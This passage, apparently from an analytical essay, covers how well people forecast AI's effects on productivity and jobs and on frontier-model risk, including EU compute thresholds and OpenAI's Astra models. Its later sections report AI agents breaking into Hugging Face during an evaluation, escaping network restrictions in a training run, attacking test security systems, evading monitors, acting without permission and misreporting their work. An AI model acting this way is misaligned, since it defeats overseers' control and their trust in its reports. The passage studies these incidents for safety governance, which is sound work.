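A company might not need a trial as large as METR's. METR's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on a logarithmic scale. If the error depends mainly on the number of tasks, a trial with 60 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.16. The developers' forecast and the measured result were 0.45 apart on that scale, nearly three standard errors. At two hours per task, 60 tasks would take one person about three weeks. A trial of that size would probably have been enough to show that the forecast was wrong, but it would not have been enough to tell a slowdown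 from no effect.

A company can't learn how an AI tool affects productivity just by using it, as the developers in METR's study showed. It also has to record what happens without AI and decide what to count. If it counts only commits, it may become very confident in an estimate that gives it little information about its releases.

The result may also depend on whether the company then reorganises its teams. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams because they have fewer problems with communication and coordination. A company that switches to smaller teams might get more from the same tool than its own trial predicted. It can test that too, for instance by reorganising one team and comparing its releases with those of the others.

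### When the tool changes during the study

People soon stop using the version of an AI tool that a study tested. METR's first trial tested models that developers have long since replaced, and Anthropic released three new frontier models while He and colleagues were collecting their data. An AI assistant can keep the same name while the model behind it changes, so even a six-month forecast of the hours it will save may partly be about a model that doesn't exist yet.

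How much this matters depends on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that the gains grew as developers used AI more, but couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. When they pretended that a new model had come out in August 2025, they estimated an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Demirer and colleagues think better models are the main cause. They looked at developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These developers' gains fell and then levelled off, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of Copilot in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. If they are right, the company that set its target in June 2025 reached it partly with models that nobody could have tested when it set the target.

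Old results can even make a forecast worse. Using the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial to predict the effect on the ten developers who returned for the second would have missed the estimated 18% reduction in completion time by 37 points. The developers' original forecast of a 24% reduction, though badly wrong in the first trial, would have missed by only 6. The second estimate is too uncertain to show that the old forecast had become accurate, but it suggests that a measurement can go out of date within a year.

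A company can avoid this problem by keeping the version it tested, if the supplier still offers it, but it gives up any improvements. Otherwise it has to repeat the trial when the model changes. In that case, a rough three-week trial after each major update may be more useful than a precise five-month one.

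## Forecasting the effects of future AI on jobs

A trial can show how much time an AI tool saves programmers, but not how many programmers companies will employ in five years. Forecasting that requires predicting how a model's capability will be turned into a usable product, what the product's price will be, and how many firms will adopt it. Adoption changes what employees do and may make the firms' output cheaper. Customers may then buy more of it, and employment depends on how much more they buy.

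The argument's fourth premise is about these extra links. It doesn't help explain why future systems are harder to predict unless some of these links become more uncertain when the system is unfamiliar.

### Cheaper work and the demand for it

Suppose an existing AI tool halves the labour needed for each translation, and translation agencies cut their prices by 30%. The effect on jobs depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, sales change by a factor of $0.7^{-\varepsilon}$, and total hours of work by a factor of $0.5 \times 0.7^{-\varepsilon}$:

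| Elasticity | Translations sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −40% |
| 1 | +43% | −29% |
| 2 | +104% | +2% |

The same tool at the same price might leave the agencies needing 40% fewer hours or slightly more than before. More tests of the tool wouldn't show which, because the missing information is about the customers.

The essay *Predicting AI job exposure* proposes testing job forecasting methods against past technologies. Businesses spent a century automating accounting with calculating machines, databases and spreadsheets. In the late 1970s, some accountants used the spreadsheet program VisiCalc to finish month-long projects in a few days. Yet the number of accountants kept rising, partly because new regulations required more accounting and partly because firms wanted more analysis, and different kinds, once it was cheap.

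Forecasters can also miss effects on jobs in which the work hardly changes. The internet didn't alter what makes a good journalist, but it undermined the local monopolies on classified advertising that had partly funded journalists' pay at American newspapers. Smartphones already existed in 2005, but according to the essay, anyone listing the jobs exposed to them would probably not have included taxi drivers, whose work Uber later transformed.

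Spreadsheets, the internet and smartphones all existed before they had their main effects on these jobs, but forecasters didn't know what products and businesses people would later build with them. The essay uses these cases because the obvious forecast fails in them, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Someone could reply that repetitive clerical jobs are still the most exposed overall. The essay answers that nobody knows in advance whether the exceptions will be larger than the general trend.

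### Three estimates of exposure

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI is judged able to do or speed up. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the best-known early estimate, that about 47% of American employment was at risk of computerisation.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, 37 as fully automatable and 33 as not automatable. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine survey ratings of each occupation, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated. A passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *AI Automation and Job Displacement Overview* defines jobs at risk as those that could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". It places production workers, most transport and logistics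 workers, and most office and administrative staff in this group.

Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would become able to do almost any task for which there was enough data, except those that require creativity, social intelligence or skilled handling of objects. Some of their predictions have held up, such as that algorithms would eventually write programs from a person's specification. But they also thought that even conversation in plain text was hard for computers, and chatbots now do this routinely.

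Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations. They kept the general approach but used a survey of what individual workers do. Suppose 1,000 people work as bookkeepers, an occupation with a high probability of automation. An estimate by occupation counts all 1,000 as at risk. If 900 of them also spend much of their time advising clients in person, an estimate by task might count only the other 100.

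Describing jobs differently cut the estimated share of American jobs at risk from 47% to 9%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with estimates ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. The American estimate fell even though the view of future computers was no more pessimistic, so two forecasters who expect the same technology can still differ by a factor of about five.

Arntz and colleagues also warned against reading even the 9% as a forecast of job losses. Economic, legal and social obstacles slow firms' adoption of technology, workers can switch tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

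In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated how exposed work tasks are to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. They separated tasks exposed to a model alone, through something like ChatGPT, from those that would also need software built on top of the model. Such software often didn't exist yet, so the raters had to imagine it.

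If a job has ten equally important tasks, with two exposed to the model alone and four more exposed with extra software, its exposure is 20% on the narrow measure and 60% on the broad one. A middle measure gives those four tasks half weight, so the job's exposure is 40%. Across all tasks in an American government database of occupations, about 15% were exposed on the narrow measure and between 47% and 56% on the broad one.

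| Study | Technology assumed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Future computers, with three kinds of task still out of reach | 10 to 20 years | 47% of US employment |
| Arntz and colleagues | Much the same | Much the same | 9% of US jobs |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models of early 2023 | No date | 15% of tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues | The same models with software yet to be built | No date | 47–56% of tasks |

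The last two rows use the same tasks and threshold, so comparing them isolates the effect of a hypothetical system fairly well. Counting software that nobody had built more than tripled the estimate, even with no improvement in the underlying models.

Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings of tasks from people and from GPT-4, and the two sets of ratings matched more closely for imaginary software than for models that people could try out. The correlation between them was 0.22 for the models alone (the narrow measure) and 0.65 with the extra software (the broad measure). People and GPT-4 gave the same answer for 81% of tasks on the narrow measure and 82% on the broad one, but more of the agreement on the narrow measure could have been due to chance. Both marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed on that measure, so they would have agreed on about 75% of tasks by marking them at random at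 that rate. On the broad measure, chance agreement would have been about 50%.

The broad ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Raters may find it easier to agree that software could help with some office task than to judge whether ChatGPT alone would halve the time. Still, they had trouble judging this even though ChatGPT existed and they could have tested it on a sample of tasks.

### How the old predictions turned out

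An exposure score without a date is hard to prove wrong, because automation may always come later. Frey and Osborne did give a rough period, until about 2033. In *Predicting Job Automation*, Sampson (2024) made an early check of their forecast using an American survey that asks workers to rate how automated their job is from 1 to 5. He compared answers published in 2011 and 2023 for 397 occupations.

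The Frey–Osborne probabilities explained 10.5% of the variation in automation across occupations in 2023. Each occupation's level of automation in 2011 explained 45.9%, and adding the probabilities raised this to only 47.7%. The probabilities explained none of the change in automation between 2011 and 2023, and Sampson's own rival model explained almost none.

When Sampson compared occupations that had started at the same level of automation in 2011, those with higher probabilities did end up slightly more automated. Going from a probability of 0 to 1 corresponded to a difference of 0.19 on the five-point scale. This doesn't necessarily mean the forecast succeeded. Each occupation's 2011 level is an average of about 30 people's answers, so it contains some random error, and the probabilities may just help to correct it.

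The same random error could explain Sampson's most surprising result, that workers in the jobs with the most automation in 2011 tended to report less of it later. A job that scored high partly by luck will usually score lower next time. Average reported automation also fell, by 0.12 points. Sampson suggests that workers no longer count familiar software as automation, and that the survey misses jobs that machines have taken over entirely, because no workers are left to answer it. The second possibility is a serious problem for the test, because the survey would then leave out the cases that Frey and Osborne predicted.

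Cebulla (2024), in *The time-less threat of automation*, compared five measures of automation risk with changes in Australian employment between 2011 and 2021. The Frey–Osborne probabilities were not associated with those changes in any of the five sectors he examined. Measures based on what technology could already do were associated with employment changes more often than measures of its future potential.

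The claim about hypothetical systems would lead us to expect this, but the associations were often the opposite of what people worried about job losses would predict. In information technology and professional services, for instance, the occupations that AI could affect most grew between 2016 and 2021. In manufacturing, total employment fell by 20% over the decade while the number of robots more than doubled, yet the occupations rated easiest to automate grew. The models rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in employment, so other causes mattered much more.

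Cebulla couldn't observe whether firms had automated anything. Growth in exposed jobs might mean that technology made the workers more valuable, that firms didn't adopt it, or that demand rose for unrelated reasons. He also describes Australia as slow to adopt new technology, so results could differ in a country that adopts it faster.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Forecasts of national productivity can also use exposure as an input. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reconstructs the calculation from rounded figures.

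About 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of these. On those tasks, they would save about 30% of the labour cost, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is 15%. The share of all tasks affected is

$$0.20 \times 0.23 = 0.046,$$

or 4.6%. Work that costs 15% less gives $1/0.85 - 1 \approx 17.6\%$ more output for the same money, so productivity rises by $0.046 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$.

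Acemoglu's own figure is lower mainly because of the last step. His paper uses Hulten's theorem, under which the total gain from small improvements equals the share of activity affected times the average cost saving. The rounded inputs give $0.046 \times 0.15 \approx 0.69\%$, while a saving of 14.3% would give 0.66%. Erdil's version is therefore a fair reconstruction, though slightly too high.

Two of Acemoglu's inputs describe different systems from the ones whose effect he wanted to predict. The 20% comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which describe models from early 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology, and depends on what computer vision cost at the time. If AI becomes cheaper, more tasks will be profitable to automate even if its abilities stay the same.

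Now suppose that 50% of tasks are exposed, 60% of those are worth automating, and the total saving is 25%. These numbers are only illustrative, though 50% is close to the broad exposure measure. Erdil's method then gives

$$0.50 \times 0.60 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.75} - 1\right) = 0.10,$$

a gain of 10%. That is about 12 times the first result, yet no single input changed by more than a factor of 2.7. A forecaster who is moderately wrong about each of several links in the same direction will be very wrong about the total.

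The choice of formula also matters more as the effects get larger. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, the only gain from cheaper work on some tasks is lower total costs, and productivity rises by $1/(1 - sc) - 1$, where $s$ is the share of tasks affected and $c$ is the saving. Erdil's formula is closer to a case in which extra output from the automated tasks keeps its full value no matter how much is produced.

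| Tasks affected | Saving | Fixed proportions | Erdil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 90% | 82% | 450% |

Economists can forecast the effects of AI like that of 2023 with little need to know whether the remaining human work limits the gains from automating the rest. For a system that does half of all tasks at a tenth of the cost, the forecast depends almost entirely on this question. This supports the fourth premise, because the link between what a system can do and its economic effects becomes more uncertain when the system is very different from existing ones, even if the forecaster knows exactly what it can do.

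### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Erdil's main objection to Acemoglu concerns the tasks that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out. Erdil distinguishes two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from what AI can already do and how fast it has improved. The other estimates how hard a task is from first principles, using facts such as the computing power of the human brain and the amount of training data available. He thinks extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI already does with at least minimal competence, but much worse for tasks it can't do at all.

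The benchmark forecasts fit this view. Forecasters predicted results quite well on several tests where models already had moderate scores, but the near-zero scores of Delphi's small models in school mathematics were little help in predicting what the largest could do.

Erdil cites past forecasters who expected future AI to be a better version of the current kind. In the 2010s, economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, because the leading systems at the time mostly classified and predicted. In 2016, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published a table of AI's abilities that included none of those that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil also quotes Frey and Osborne, who wrote that computers depend on programmers to specify rules for every contingency. The quotation is a little unfair to them, since they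 also put great weight on machine learning.

If most of the economic gains over ten years come from tasks that AI couldn't do at the start, an estimate based on the tasks exposed to AI at that point will be far too low. In that case, Acemoglu's result is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI gets cheaper and more widespread but stays about as capable as it was. It might be quite accurate under that condition and still be a poor forecast for 2034.

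The alternative method has problems of its own. Erdil takes the brain to perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so a person uses about $10^{24}$ in the billion seconds up to the age of 30. Developers can already use that much compute for training but haven't found an algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that the compute needed to find one lies between the total people have already used, perhaps $10^{30}$ FLOP, and $10^{45}$, a physical upper limit on the useful computation in evolution. He treats each factor of ten in that range as equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says that other considerations should push the chance well above 10%.

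That answer assumes that each factor of ten is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. It also concerns human-level AI, and to predict the effect on jobs, a forecaster would still need to work out the product, its price, its adoption and the demand for its output. The track records of extrapolation and forecasting from first principles aren't comparable either. Many forecasts made by extrapolation have failed, whereas the most famous forecast from first principles, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, hasn't reached its target date.

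Acemoglu also has good reasons for caution. He bases his estimates of savings on existing studies of people at work, and he argues that even his overall estimate may be too high because early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The programmer trials show how much the kind of task can matter, since they gave opposite results for a simple task and for large projects. Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology, and Eloundou and colleagues expect this to delay the effects of language models.

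Over two or three years, the slow steps between AI becoming able to do a task and jobs changing probably matter most, so Acemoglu's approach seems the better starting point. Over ten years, the list of exposed tasks will probably change. A forecaster could give separate estimates for tasks that AI can already do and tasks it might learn, so that a large error in the second estimate wouldn't hide an accurate first one.

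### What people can see in 2026

The effects of existing AI on employment are also disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI has caused large job losses overall, and the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

A gap like this doesn't measure how many jobs have disappeared. If exposed employment fell from 100 to 81 while other employment stayed at 100, the gap would be 19%. It would also be 19% if exposed employment stayed at 100 and other employment grew to about 123. Even if exposed employment did fall, something other than AI might have caused it.

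Remote work could also explain why firms hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. Many of these are office jobs that people can do from home, and firms may have become reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare exposed jobs that people have to do on site with remote jobs that AI hardly affects. If hiring of young people fell only in the first group, AI would be the more likely cause. But AI exposure and remote work so often go together that there may be too few jobs of either kind for a clear answer. Higher interest rates or cutbacks after over-hiring could also affect beginners more in some industries than in others.

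Amanda's article *AI job predictions are just hunches dressed up like facts*, in the newsletter Not-Ship, reports that most studies of AI's actual effect on the labour market have found no widespread job loss. She quotes an Anthropic report that found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer and works in a shop instead widens the employment gap without adding to unemployment.

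Adoption of AI is easier to measure than its effects on jobs, but forecasts of adoption still depend on how the forecaster assumes it will grow. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census question reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share keeps rising by 4 points every eight months, it will reach 50% in 4.7 years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will reach 50% in 2.7 years. The share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, and a firm that tries a chatbot once may count the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

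Current predictions about jobs have little settled evidence to build on. Amanda lists three headlines: AI can already replace 11.7% of the American workforce, it will affect almost 40% of jobs, and AI and automation will take 6% of American jobs by 2030. All three could be true, because replacing, affecting and taking a job are different things. Only the third gives a date and a checkable outcome, and checking it would still require an estimate of what employment would have been without AI.

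The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable systems, and Acemoglu and Erdil disagree partly about the same thing. If these disagreements are still large after another decade of data on existing AI, that will suggest that better information about current systems doesn't help much in predicting the effects of very capable ones.

### Forecasts that change people's plans

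In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

Hinton's advice about training doesn't follow from his claim about capability. Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI halves that time. A hospital could then do the same work with 20% fewer radiologists, but it would need all of them again if the amount of work grew by 25%. Regulators also have to approve the software, and somebody has to take responsibility when it misses a tumour. Arntz and colleagues mention such legal and ethical obstacles as a reason firms don't automate everything they could.

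The advice could also have changed the outcome. A country with 30,000 radiologists might have 1,000 retire and 1,200 qualify each year. At that rate, it would have 31,000 after five years. If a prediction deters half of the students, and the smaller classes start to qualify after those five years, the number would fall by 400 a year and reach 29,000 five years later. A forecast of a 3% decline over the ten years would appear correct, even though AI had replaced no radiologists.

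A prediction of job losses could also prevent some of them. Students might choose other careers before firms have to dismiss anyone, or a government might pay for retraining. But the prediction could instead help cause automation. If fewer students chose radiology and the shortage drove up radiologists' pay, hospitals would have more reason to buy AI.

Such reactions affect forecasts about existing systems too, but people have more time to act on a distant forecast and less chance to check it first. A student worried about an existing tool can ask hospitals how they use it, but one who hears about a system expected in ten years has only the forecast. Amanda argues that charts and percentages make such guesses seem more authoritative than they are.

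Forecasters can limit the problem by predicting intermediate outcomes as well as employment. For example, they can forecast how accurately a program will read a fixed set of medical scans. That forecast is fairly easy to score because students' career choices have little effect on the program's accuracy. They can also forecast how many hospitals will use the program and how many hours of work each scan will take. If employment then differs from the forecast, they could use these intermediate results to tell whether the error lay in the technology, in its adoption, or in what people did after hearing the prediction.

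## Decisions about models that have not been trained

A developer has to decide whether to start a training run, and how tightly to secure it, before the model exists. It can wait until it has tested the model to decide whether to release it. Regulators also have to choose when their rules take effect. A rule that applies only after testing rests on better evidence, but it can't prevent anything that happens before then.

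### The compute threshold in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that could do large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total.

A developer can work out a model's training compute from its plans. By the rule of six, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. If the developer later decides to use another $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, so on a plain reading the extra stage would bring the model under the stricter rules.

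The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the requirement or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have to allocate the compute for a large training run in advance, so the duty to notify can begin before training starts.

The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. To make that argument while the model is still in training, the developer has to forecast what the finished model will be able to do, which is much harder than predicting its compute.

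### Compute as a stand-in for ability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. It is also one of the few facts about an untrained model that its developer can control. According to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

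Compute meets that standard only if recipes stay similar. Suppose, for illustration, that better recipes cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, and the new model would fall below the threshold. Post-training can have a similar effect, as the largest Delphi model's gains from reinforcement learning showed. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, criticises such one-dimensional thresholds as a significant shift from the Act's original technology-neutral definition.

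The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and allows it to designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. But lowering the threshold also brings in more harmless models, and a designation requires evidence about the particular model, which usually means testing it. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which planned models to examine, but a poor predictor of whether a particular model will be dangerous.

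### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission has accepted as adequate for this purpose. Its safety chapter commits signatories to making forecasts. For most systemic risks, they must define tiers of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

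The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Developers must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. They have an advantage over outside forecasters here because they know their own plans and can test their latest unreleased models.

A range of dates can satisfy this commitment and still be too wide to be useful, like the interval of nearly eight years for matching human experts on RE-Bench. A probability distribution is easier to score. Suppose a company gives itself a 20% chance of exceeding the tier by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2027, then exceeds it in March 2027. The Brier scores are $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for the first date and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the second. One company's result proves little, but the Commission's AI Office receives every signatory's framework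 and could compare many such estimates with the outcomes.

Signatories have a reason to keep these records themselves. When they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must add a safety margin for possible errors, and the Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one factor to consider. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, even if the current test results are fine.

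OpenAI uses a scheme of its own, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The rules in these documents rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Rule | Evidence | System concerned |
|---|---|---|
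| $10^{25}$ FLOP presumption | Compute planned or used | Hypothetical or actual |
| Date of exceeding the next risk tier | Forecast | Hypothetical |
| How later versions may differ (in the report on each model) | Plans for the next six months | Hypothetical |
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | Tests, plus a safety margin | Actual |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Tests and expert judgement | Actual |

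### GPT-6 Astra

Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that, in December 2025, the company was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The assumption seems to have been sound, but OpenAI both made it and chose the label, so the label is not an independent check.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

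OpenAI had been testing Astra over the previous few days, so the announcement was a provisional judgement about a system that already existed. OpenAI knew far more about Astra than a forecaster could know about an untrained model, although outsiders could not check the results.

Nobody can score "cannot rule out" as a forecast, because it doesn't give a probability and would be true at both 3% and 90%. This may not matter much for the decision, because precautions can be worth taking even when the probability is low. If stronger controls cost \$100 million in delays and an attack would cost \$5 billion, the controls are worth the cost if they reduce the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points.

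By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

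OpenAI released Astra two days later, with limits on its cyber capabilities. The classification had come only 25 days after the first announcement, following more testing of a model that already existed. The results are little evidence of how well anyone can forecast such abilities, because judging that would require a prediction dated before the training run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The trend from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI reason to expect that GPT-6.1 Astra would respect its limits at least as well as GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received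 about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

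GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A forecaster could therefore have been right about its capability and wrong about whether it would stay within its limits. The press accounts all rely on an interview that OpenAI's head of safety systems gave to *The Wall Street Journal* and omit the scores, so it's hard to say how large the decline was.

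The earlier improvement may also have been less clear than it looked. A model that makes no attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Different tasks and safeguards might explain why this result differs from OpenAI's, but a forecaster would still extend a different trend depending on which test they used.

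### Making a hypothetical system actual in stages

Developers can publish a forecast before training begins, as Marin did for its models' loss, then test copies of the model saved during training and revise the forecast after each test, rather than waiting to test the finished model. Each revision requires fewer assumptions about the model because more of its training is complete.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the finished model will exceed a risk tier. It tests a copy saved a quarter of the way through, using a warning score that 80% of the models that end up exceeding the tier would reach, but only 10% of the others. If the copy reaches the warning score, the probability rises to

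$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 67\%.$$

If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%. The developer could pause to strengthen its safeguards in the first case and continue in the second. The 80% and 10% are invented, though, and real rates would have to come from past runs with recorded forecasts and intermediate results. There have been few frontier runs, and a saved copy that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

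The developer also has to decide how often to test. Signatories of the Code commit to lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. AIGI (2025), an Oxford initiative on AI governance, similarly recommends sorting systems into risk tiers at defined points throughout their lifecycle. The blog post *OpenAI preparedness framework* describes OpenAI's original 2023 plan to test at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute usually means compute adjusted for better algorithms.

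In the simplest hinted scaling law from earlier, with $\beta_1 = 1.5$, doubling compute raises an accuracy of 50% to about 61%, and increasing it tenfold raises accuracy from 50% to 82%. Testing at each doubling would therefore keep surprises fairly small if the law held. But reinforcement learning can bring large gains with little compute, so a developer would probably need to test more often during that stage, perhaps after a fixed number of steps.

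Developers can also begin with smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It started the large run on 28 August. Researchers predict loss from small models in a similar way, but they use a formula that has been checked across many model sizes. Nobody has shown that a comparable formula predicts whether a model will stay within its limits.

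### Risks during training

Tests before release come too late to prevent harm during training, and testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In September, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent used an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint dates this incident to 20 September, but Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September.

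OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The company had written in August that after its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this was one of those alerts, staff took much longer than planned.

OpenAI's Critical level has a related problem. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, but OpenAI can find out that a model has reached it only by testing, after some of the development has taken place. Astra presumably had many of its cyber abilities before the tests of early August. A developer therefore has to act on a forecast to protect the training that produces a dangerous ability. With frequent tests, the forecast doesn't have to look as far ahead, but the safeguards still have to suit the model as it will be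 at the next test.

Safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, are one way to make developers justify such forecasts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In guidelines of 29 September, OpenAI extended the idea to reinforcement learning. Unlike a safety case for deployment, one for continuing a run has to cover a model that will exist only after more training.

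The proposal did not firmly require a safety case for a training run to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. More concrete measures included limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, having models saved during the run attack the sandbox, and setting alerts that pause training automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

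A safety case may depend on several safeguards failing independently. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1 run out of 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. The chance of an undetected escape is then 1 in 1,000. But if a fifth of the escapes are by models that always evade the monitors, the chance is about 1 in 360. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Evidence that monitoring worked on the last model may therefore not apply to the next.

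Developers can rely less on forecasts by choosing safeguards that would work for a wide range of models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and Singh reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional protections. However, the agent in the September incident was also supposed to be offline, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have since found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.
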